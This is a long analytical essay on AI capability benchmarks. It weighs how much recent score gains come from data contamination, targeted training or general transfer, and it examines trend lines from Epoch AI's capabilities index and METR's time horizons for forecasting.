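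Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark. Some tests required details that the task description did not mention, such as a specific function name, and others checked for features that the description left out. A model that had not been exposed to the original fixes would score about 84% if it solved every sound problem and failed every faulty one. Near and above that level, a higher score may be a sign that the model has been exposed to the answers.

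OpenAI found such signs in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. For one problem, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly specify, and the model's reasoning included the fact that the real software had added this parameter at about that time. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the task for at least some problems.

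Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark flawed. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10%, well below what the audit implies. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise* that about 30% of the Pro tasks were also broken.

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. Because the model might have seen old vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built a version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, as it explains in *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra scored 39% on this version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The new vulnerabilities may also have been harder, so exposure may not explain the whole difference. The original benchmark overstated Astra's level, but the improvement over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was real. Astra also did much better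 than Sol on the new version, and it found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities.

### Private questions of a known kind

FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems, nearly all of them private. The best score was about 5% when the tier came out in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no model had solved, according to a Chinese news report, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026).

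The two scores come from different versions of the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a revision in June 2026 corrected 12 of the tier's problems and removed 7. That left 43, two of them public, so a score of 97.6% means 40 of the 41 private problems. The errors can explain only a little of the rise. Even if all 19 faulty problems had been impossible to pass, the best model of July 2025 would have solved only about 8% of the others.

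OpenAI had access to some of FrontierMath's private problems because it paid for the benchmark. In the original version, it had the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* checked for signs of a leak by comparing results on the two groups. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the withheld ones. The difference could be due to chance, but a leak would produce the opposite pattern. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a similar result for an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, which solved eight problems, five of them withheld.

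Anthropic has no such access, and its models have also done well. In OpenAI's comparison, which Vellum reproduces, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2%. Memorised solutions therefore probably don't explain most of the rise, but targeted training may well do so. Each FrontierMath answer is a number or other object that a program can check, so developers can use RL to train models on similar problems, which they can pay mathematicians to write.

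Even unpublished problems sometimes have a published shortcut. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The mathematician who wrote the problem had not known about the preprint.

First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, asks for complete proofs instead of checkable answers. In October it gave five systems ten problems with human solutions of at most 12 pages, and thirty experts graded the results without knowing which system had written them. GPT-6 Astra solved seven. ProofCouncil, an academic team's harness built on Astra, solved nine. Each had solved two fewer in the previous round. A system built on Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, solved none, and reviewers judged it generally weaker than OpenAI's best model of December 2025.

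The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, using freelance projects that clients had paid for. People judge whether an AI agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. At first, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

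Most of the index's projects are private, but freelance work is an obvious target for training, and developers can buy similar projects from the companies that supply them with experts and practice tasks. Practice is harder to arrange than in mathematics, though, because each attempt is long and a person may have to judge the result. Anthropic's two models came out about seven weeks apart, and the company presumably had much the same practice material for both. Fable belongs to a more expensive and probably larger class of model, so size or the compute used to answer may have contributed a good deal to Fable's lead over the other model.

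### Unfamiliar games and positions

Epoch AI's Mystery Game Puzzles, from July 2026, comes close to a secret task. It has 100 positions from a puzzle-like variant of a well-known game, and Epoch AI withholds the game's name, the instructions, sample positions and records of the models' answers. Developers can't easily prepare for this particular test, though their models' training data probably includes text about the game.

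Its public partner, Chess Puzzles, was hard for models at first. In December 2025 no leading model reached 40%, while the best of Epoch AI's human testers solved 75% of a somewhat harder sample. Each game has only 100 puzzles, so comparing the two would reveal a difference in how fast successive models improve only if that difference were large.

One study makes such a comparison for older models, but only in chess. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested models on 500 familiar positions, 500 less familiar ones and 500 random ones. Each familiar position had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. The researchers made the less familiar positions by playing ten random moves for each side from the normal starting position, and the random ones by scattering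 pieces over the board. The random positions would almost never arise in a real game.

Their main measure is the value that a move gives away, in hundredths of a pawn. Lower is better. The worst possible score is 1,000, which an illegal move also receives. These averages, some of them worked out from the percentage changes that the researchers report, show how OpenAI's models improved:

| Positions | GPT-4o | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, moderate reasoning |
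|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 171 | 51 | 12 |
| Less familiar | 552 | 493 | 72 |
| Random | 898 | 846 | 299 |

With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's loss was 70% lower than GPT-4o's on familiar positions but only 6% lower on random ones. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that progress is mainly better recall. They also argue that reasoning mostly amplifies what a model has memorised, because it lowered the loss by a larger percentage on familiar positions than on random ones.

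The table supports a milder conclusion. OpenAI's main advance in that period was training models to reason at length, and the comparison at minimal reasoning largely excludes it. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's loss was 93% lower than GPT-4o's on familiar positions and 67% lower on random ones. Most, but not all, of the improvement carried over to positions that no one would have practised.

Illegal moves are better evidence of a weakness, because the rules are the same in every position. Gemini 3 Flash, at its lowest reasoning setting, chose an illegal move in 0.2% of familiar positions and 51.6% of random ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, with extended reasoning off, the figures were 2.2% and 72.0%. Almost half of Claude's total consists of badly formatted answers, which the researchers counted as illegal because they could not read them as moves. The pattern still held when they used a different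 notation for the moves. These models had learned the rules well enough for normal chess but could not apply them reliably elsewhere, at least with little or no extended reasoning.

Each test in ARC-AGI-3 puts the player in a new situation, a small turn-based game without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. *ARC-AGI-3* has 25 public games and 110 private ones, half of which the ARC Prize Foundation uses to test commercial models. The private games are harder than the public ones, and the designers deliberately gave them different mechanics. Soon after the benchmark's release in March 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. By November several models had scored above 97%. The figures below come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

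| Model | Month in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
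| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small score almost the same on the older grid puzzles, but Sonnet scores 70 points higher on the games. Inkling's skill at the older puzzles, which developers have had years to train for, evidently did not carry over to the games. Sonnet may have a more general ability to explore and plan, or Anthropic may have trained it on interactive games, and the scores are consistent with both explanations.

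Scores also depend on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness, in which the model keeps only the notes it writes, and 99.9% with one that preserves its hidden reasoning between turns. ARC Prize plans to publish both kinds of result in future, so 62.7% is probably the fairer figure to compare with earlier models' scores. It is still far higher than GPT-5.6's score. With the fuller harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

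The private games can't have been in the training data unless they leaked, and they differ enough from the public games to make narrow preparation less useful. But developers have known the format since March and could have trained on thousands of generated games, as they could with the older grid puzzles. That training would be targeted but fairly broad. A model that learned to explore any small grid game would have a useful skill, though the skill might not transfer to exploring somewhere like an unfamiliar office.

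Earthborne Rangers, a long board game that Epoch AI uses as a test, is a less likely target for training. The game is obscure, there is little useful advice about it online, and one playthrough of the tested segment takes an experienced person two to four hours. When Epoch AI introduced the test in July 2026, models scored far below an expert and hardly improved with practice. By October, Epoch AI was seeing scores above the human median. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more of the game's 21 objectives with ten playthroughs than with two. Developers seem unlikely to have trained for this game, so the gain is good evidence of transfer from other long tasks.

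Progress on murder mysteries has been more uneven. Honkaku Bench's *A benchmark for honkaku (本格) deduction* uses 70 cases from a private student competition, and the model has to explain the crime as well as name the culprit. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 12.9% of the cases and the later Opus 4.8 solved 10.0%, a difference that chance could easily produce, so the changes between the two models did not noticeably help with this kind of deduction. Claude Fable 5, from the more expensive class, solved 34.3%. A larger model is one possible reason for the higher score, as on the Remote Labor Index.

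*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google, tests models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The researchers developed them from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of a question, the average fell to 86%. Most of the errors involved visual perception.

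The lower figure does not necessarily mean that the variants were less familiar. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each try would get all five tries right about 86% of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86). The result still shows that a good single-try score can hide failures that matter in use. For a company that relies on a model to do the same simple job every day, the rate of getting all five right is the more relevant measure.

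### Problems whose answers nobody had

A model cannot have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. In August 2026 the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of problems posed by Paul Erdős, chose 68 of the 652 that remained unsolved. He picked them for their mathematical interest and difficulty, and he and Adamczewski turned them into a benchmark in *FrontierMath Erdős*. A model has a budget of $300 per problem and must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

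GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 solved none, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five. It solved one of these in all six attempts and another in all four, but it solved none of the remaining 63, most of which it tried two to five times. Its failures were therefore due mainly to problems that did not suit its methods, rather than to bad luck in a single attempt.

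The Lean requirement probably lowers these scores. Epoch AI cites an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines to write out in Lean. The test's advantage is that it counts failures. OpenAI published a broad range of new results from an internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, and Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves 15 mathematical conjectures in 3 days* (2026) describes a project whose proofs Lean also checked. These results establish that models can solve open problems, but to estimate how often they do, a forecaster also needs to know how many problems the models tried.

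A model that solves an open problem can't have recalled the solution, unless it was already in a paper that specialists had forgotten, like the 2011 preprint. But the developer may still have trained the model heavily on that kind of problem. For example, a developer can train a model on thousands of solved problems in number theory and combinatorics, using Lean to check every attempt, and the model can then apply the same techniques to an unsolved one.

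Such training does not automatically help a model solve problems beyond those it practiced on. Brand (2026), in *Let's teach an LLM to play a game*, used RL to teach a model the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. After practice with three and four disks, the model could also solve two-disk puzzles and a few five-disk ones. It made no progress with six or seven disks, even when a longer run included six-disk puzzles. This was one hobbyist's experiment with an old model of about a billion parameters, so it is only weak evidence about the leading models. But it makes their success on open problems more impressive, because a model can master easy cases without becoming able to solve harder ones.

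Solving historical ciphers is better evidence of transfer than solving mathematics problems, because developers have little commercial reason to train models for it. AFP reported in October 2026 that people using general-purpose models had solved dozens of these ciphers. Carter Church, an engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said AI had helped crack most of the list since mid-September. Nobody had published these solutions before. A correct solution is usually easy to recognise, because a wrong key rarely produces a long, sensible letter.

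Codebreaking draws on abilities that developers train heavily. A codebreaker has to write programs that try many keys, then check the results and recognise old French or Latin. Practice at coding and long problem-solving could therefore carry over without any practice at ciphers. This kind of transfer makes benchmark trends useful. But the ciphers were not a controlled test, because different people chose which ones to try and how much help to give the models. Failed attempts were also unlikely to make the news.

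In forecasting contests, nobody knows the answers when the models make their predictions. AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, the first time an AI system had won. In a separate Metaculus comparison, on questions from May to August, a team of ten professional forecasters scored 0.26 points per question more than the ten best bots, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the gap had been 20 points.

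Developers and start-ups have good reason to train models on forecasting, unlike ciphers. Thousands of old questions now have known answers, and a program can score the probability a model assigned to each. A developer has to hide anything written after the question's date from the model, but can otherwise run RL on these questions much as on mathematics. The contests show that the resulting skill carries over to future events, but not how much of it would have appeared without this training.

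### Where the results conflict

Taken at face value, GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that it improved much more on some tests than on others. It scored more than 50 points higher than its predecessor on ARC-AGI-3, even with the standard harness. Yet The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that both models scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's general index. The gain on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, was moderate, from 65.7% to 72.6% in OpenAI's figures.

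Either training on interactive games or a threshold effect would explain this pattern. ARC Prize observed that leading models tend either to fail to understand a game or to understand it and play about as efficiently as a person, so a modest gain in understanding can produce a huge gain in score. Astra also stood out at about the same time on other tasks, including Earthborne Rangers, Erdős problems and ciphers. This gives the threshold explanation some support, because no single narrow training programme would cover all of these tasks. However, they all reward working at length on a problem with definite rules.

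Results for open-weight models conflict in a similar way. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that they were about four months behind closed models on general benchmarks. On First Proof's new problems, the system built on Kimi K3 did worse than a closed model from at least seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Inkling 2 Small score well on the older ARC puzzles but close to zero on the newer games. Training aimed at well-known benchmarks is a natural explanation, and Epoch AI already suspected that developers of open-weight models do more of it.

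Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps, and one model gets each step right 99% of the time while another gets it right 95% of the time. The stronger model would complete about 60% of such proofs and the weaker one about 8%, though they would look nearly equal on a test of single steps. Some of the gap on new tasks may therefore come from the tasks' length rather than their novelty.

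For the leading closed models, memorised answers can explain only a small part of recent progress. Gains also clearly transfer to tasks that developers probably did not train for, such as ciphers and an obscure board game. How much of each gain transfers is much less certain, because most of these tests have no matched public task for comparison. The chess study, which comes closest to a matched comparison, found substantial but incomplete transfer in models that are now old.

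Most of the successes also come from tasks with a definite right answer. Performance can be weaker on parts of a task that lack one, as in First Proof, where reviewers graded exposition and citations as well as correctness. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems, but only four of its ten answers cited earlier work adequately. ProofCouncil solved nine, but a third of its answers received negative average scores for writing quality.

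## What benchmark trend lines can and cannot support

Forecasters usually draw a line through the scores of successive leading models and extend it, rather than work from single test results. Two lines get most of the attention, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), measured in points, and METR's time horizon, measured in hours of human work. Both have risen quickly and fairly regularly since 2024. People disagree about what makes them rise, and about whether a point or an hour means the same thing at the low end of the line as at the high end.

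### How researchers fit the lines

Epoch AI fits straight lines to ECI scores, using only models that set a record when they came out. For ten models that do not write long chains of reasoning, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the line rises by about 6 points a year. For 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rises by 14 points a year. The reasoning line also starts about 5 points above the non-reasoning line, so reasoning models brought a jump in scores as well as faster growth.

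If the reasoning line continues, it will reach 170 on 1 January 2027. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval runs from 166 to 176. The interval allows for errors in the scores and for the scatter of models around the line, but not for a change in the trend. One such change came in December 2024, when o1 came out with a score of 142.7. The non-reasoning line stood at 134 in the middle of that month, with an upper limit of 139.

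To test for acceleration, Epoch AI compared eight curves in April 2026, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It tried them on the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML. The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to some date, predicted the next six months, then added another language model to the data and repeated the process. This tests whether a curve predicts later results, not just whether it fits earlier ones.

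On the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves also did well, so the test supports the claim that progress has sped up but doesn't show exactly how much. The test also doesn't remove hindsight, because the researchers already knew when reasoning models had arrived.

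WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. On this benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, conditions that have not been a focus of recent RL. Epoch AI has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it may have missed an acceleration. But the three measures that did accelerate are concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers have targeted and computers can grade.

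For the time horizon, METR estimates how long a skilled person takes over each task and fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The formula is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

where p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes. α rises with the model's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the t at which p is 50%, so log₂ t = α/β. With invented values of 3.6 for α and 0.6 for β, the horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. The same model would complete about 92% of four-minute tasks and 9% of 16-hour tasks. If a successor's α were 4.2, its horizon would be 128 minutes.

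*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR's other measure, the METR Capability Index (MCI), gives a model's capability as a score instead of a length of time.

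### What made the lines steeper

In an earlier analysis with data going back to December 2021, Epoch AI estimated that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year after. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI links both accelerations to reasoning models and RL.

OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, though, five months after the estimated break in the ECI, and non-reasoning models had already begun to improve faster. In Epoch AI's table, the highest score for a non-reasoning model rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points in the year to GPT-4.5. The flat first year may be partly due to error, since GPT-4's score could plausibly be anywhere from 121 to 130. Better data, larger pretraining runs and other kinds of post-training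 could explain gains in these models, but long chains of reasoning cannot, because the models did not use them.

Splitting the frontier by developer, as nostalgebraist did, makes the RL explanation more convincing because it shows OpenAI speeding up in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check of this.

| Developer | From | To | ECI gain | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
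| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 2.6 | 2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, May 2024 | o1, December 2024 | 13.9 | 23 |
| OpenAI | o1, December 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 7.3 | 11 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 11.1 | 12 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 20.4 | 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 14.7 | 18 |

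The dates of the changes agree with nostalgebraist's account, but their sizes fit it less closely. OpenAI made a large jump with o1 and then improved at a steady rate. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by about 40%, or by about 70% if the last row ends with Claude Fable 5 instead of Opus 5. Fable 5 came out six weeks earlier and scored slightly higher. Because swapping one model changes the result that much, a developer's slope over a single year is a weak basis for a forecast.

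METR has proposed another cause for Anthropic's recent speed-up: AI is now accelerating the company's research. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had probably contributed at the start.

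Readers cannot check that attribution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published scores are stronger evidence of a faster rate than of its cause.

Targeted training makes even the rate of improvement harder to interpret. METR's estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because the analysis understates Anthropic's earlier scores, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the second explanation is right, the size of the acceleration depends on a difference in training that outsiders cannot observe.

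The shape of Anthropic's curve is also disputed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change in rate, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. The difference matters for forecasts. METR's recent line rises by about 29 points a year, up from roughly 15. If a single jump had produced the extra 14 points, the next year's gain would fall back to about 15.

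### Evidence that would separate the causes

AI help with research can't explain the 2024 break. Popst, in a comment on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that the ECI accelerated at least 18 months before coding models sped up researchers. Both explanations remain possible for Anthropic's break in late 2025, and they lead to different expectations.

If large-scale RL caused the speed-up, each developer's trend line should have one break and then run roughly straight. If AI help caused it, companies with similar coding models should speed up at about the same time, and their lines should keep bending upwards as the models improve. OpenAI's steady gain of 11 or 12 points a year through July 2026 fits the RL account better, as does Google DeepMind's finding of no significant overall acceleration in its research. But released models lag behind research, so a speed-up in mid-2026 might not have reached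 the public scores yet.

Growth in RL compute provides another test of what caused the acceleration. Popst suspects that the acceleration is temporary, because developers are scaling up expensive methods from a very low base. Suppose a company uses 99 units of compute for pretraining and 1 for RL. If it doubles the total to 200 and gives all the extra to RL, RL compute increases about a hundredfold. Doubling the total again in the same way increases RL compute only about threefold. Progress should therefore slow once RL takes up a large share of compute if RL drove the acceleration, but it need not slow if AI research assistance did.

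The faster fall in pretraining loss suggests that RL was not the only cause of the gains in 2026. But AI-assisted research is only one of several possible reasons for the faster fall.

The most direct test would measure how much faster researchers work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how large this effect would have to be. She treats capability as training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so their growth rates add on a logarithmic scale. If methods contribute m a year and compute contributes c, doubling the total growth rate while compute grows at the same rate requires methods to contribute 2m + c. That is 2.5 times their old rate if c is half of m, and three times if the two are equal.

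Researchers also need compute for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, so progress in methods rises with the square root of labour. Making methods advance two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because researchers find the easier improvements first. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is consistent with that estimate but weak evidence for so large a number. A company could test the effect by withholding its newest model from randomly chosen research teams and comparing their progress with that of other teams. If the model made research only 50% faster, AI help could not account for a doubling in the pace of progress under Cotra's assumptions.

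### Whether a point or an hour keeps its meaning

An acceleration in ECI points is an acceleration in ability only if a point represents the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. The ECI has no natural unit to guarantee this, and the distances between models depend on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same type of S-shaped curve. METR's finding that Anthropic gains points about twice as fast therefore doesn't establish that its models gain twice as much usefulness per year.

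Conclusions drawn from time horizons also depend on how one counts growth, even though minutes are real units. If the horizon goes from one hour to two, four and then eight hours at equal intervals, growth looks steady when counted in doublings, at one per interval, but looks rapidly accelerating when counted in hours, at one, then two, then four.

METR's method also assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount with each doubling of task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models by replacing log₂ t in METR's formula with a flexible curve fitted to the data. The curve was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so a 15-minute task was hardly more difficult for a model than a 4-minute one.

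As a result, raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In an invented example, 3-minute tasks have a difficulty of 5.0, 30-minute tasks 5.5 and 5-hour tasks 8.5. If models gain 0.25 units of ability a month, the first increase takes two months and the second a year. A chart of horizons would show progress slowing to a sixth of its former rate, even though ability rose steadily.

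The flexible curve predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's formula did, by every measure the researchers used. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For the strongest models, the two methods gave almost the same results.

Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis does not overturn METR's trend. Their ability estimates, when rescaled and plotted directly, almost coincided with METR's published horizons. METR's curve may therefore be a good record of ability on these tasks while its labels in minutes are misleading in one region. Another flat or steep region could appear beyond 30 hours, where there is little data, and a forecaster extending the line to weeks or months would have no warning of it.

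Few of the longest tasks have measured human completion times. METR (2026) increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in its January update. But *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that only five of the 31 have measured human times, while the rest have estimates. No measured time in its sample exceeds 18.5 hours.

An error that changes all task times by the same factor has little effect on the trend. If every task took people twice as long as estimated, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, although the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%.

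METR may have recruited stronger people for harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested. If the resulting error grows with task length, it would change the slope of the trend. For example, a reported rise from 1 hour to 16 hours is four doublings. If the longer tasks would really take a typical person 32 hours, the rise would be five doublings, and a reported doubling time of 3.6 months would become 2.9 months.

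Saturation also makes horizons harder to estimate. The estimate is easy when a model solves the short tasks and fails the long ones, but the best models began to solve METR's hardest tasks too. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's November update added longer tasks, so the latest horizons are based partly on different tasks than the earlier ones.

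Benchmark makers generally replace saturated tests with ones that current models do badly on, and developers may then train specifically for those tests. A trend assembled from successive replacements therefore partly reflects how quickly developers close gaps that testers have pointed out. That rate may be wrong for forecasting progress on tasks that nobody has pointed out.

### One line with two possible causes

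Suppose that scores on tested tasks rise 10 points a year on a scale like the ECI's. If progress is mostly general, 9 of those points might come from improvement that all tasks share and 1 from targeted training. If progress is mostly targeted, 2 might come from shared improvement and 8 from targeted training, but the chart of past scores would look the same.

After three years, a tested task has gained 30 ECI points in both the mostly general and the mostly targeted world. A task that nobody has trained for has gained 27 points in the mostly general world and 6 in the mostly targeted one. If both tasks start at a score of 20%, and the ECI's S-shaped curve has a slope of 0.09, the tested task reaches 79% in either world. The untrained task reaches 74% in the mostly general world and 30% in the mostly targeted one.

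A short formula extends this to other forecasts:

gain = t × (g + s × k × e)

Here t is the number of years, and g and e are again the general and targeted gains per year. s is the share of the targeted gain that carries over to the task in question, from 0 to 1. k is spending on targeted training relative to the past, so it is 1 if spending continues and 0 if it stops. (Real gains need not be proportional to spending.)

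| Forecast | s | k | Years | Mostly general world | Mostly targeted world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested task, spending continues | 1 | 1 | 3 | 30 | 30 |
| Similar task, spending continues | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 9.8 | 8.4 |
| Untrained task, three months ahead | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Untrained task, three years ahead | 0 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 6 |
| Tested task, spending halves | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 28.5 | 18 |
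| Tested task, spending stops | 1 | 0 | 3 | 27 | 6 |

If developers stopped targeted training, the worlds would soon differ even on the tested tasks. After a year, scores would be 1 point below the old trend line in the mostly general world and 8 points below it in the mostly targeted one. Epoch AI's interval for the start of 2027 extends about 4 points below its trend, so only the 8-point shortfall would stand out.

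No leading developer is likely to run this experiment on purpose. WeirdML is a partial substitute, since little RL training targeted its set-up. Its scores kept rising without accelerating, which, taken at face value, suggests a real general gain, but also that much of the acceleration on the other measures came from targeted training. WeirdML's limit of five attempts and lack of tools weaken that reading, because they may prevent models from using a general skill, such as working persistently on a long problem, that they would show under normal conditions.

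General gains can also depend on targeted spending. Suppose that 5 of the 9 general points gained each year come from RL on coding and mathematics that transfers to other tasks, and 4 come from better pretraining. An untrained task would gain 27 points in three years with that spending, but only 12 in the next three if it stopped. Broad improvement on a test of secret tasks therefore wouldn't show that gains would continue at the same rate on a smaller budget.

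### Forecasts that need more than a trend line

The trends are a sound basis for predicting scores about a year ahead on tasks similar to the tested ones, as long as developers keep investing. In the table, such a forecast differs by 1.4 points between the two worlds, less than the usual uncertainty in one model's ECI score. A forecaster can therefore expect better performance on next year's coding benchmarks without knowing how much of the gains come from scale and how much from targeted training.

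Short forecasts for untrained tasks are safe but less useful, because scores change little in either world. Over three months, the two worlds differ by less than 2 points. Over several years, the forecast depends mostly on what caused past gains, so a forecaster needs the kind of evidence that secret tasks could provide.

Inferring economic effects from a benchmark trend line requires several more steps. Employers usually need better than 50% reliability, and the time-horizon formula gives much shorter horizons at higher reliability. With the invented β of 0.6, a model's horizon at 80% success is about one-fifth of its horizon at 50%, because 2^(1.39/0.6) ≈ 5. At 99% it would be about 1/200, though the curve is much less trustworthy that far from the middle.

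Real work may be harder than benchmark tasks of the same length, too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based time horizons with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the benchmark-based estimates by converting ECI scores into time horizons, so the exact ratios depend on that conversion. These companies train the models and do much of the kind of work that the benchmarks imitate, so one would expect a smaller gap there than almost anywhere else.

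Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. Four months is a short period, but a growing gap would be a bigger problem for forecasters than a large constant one. If real-work horizons were always 33 times shorter than benchmark horizons, they would lag by about five doublings, or a year and a half at 3.6 months each, and forecasters could add that delay to the benchmark trend. A fixed delay would not work if real-work horizons doubled more slowly, because the lag would keep growing.

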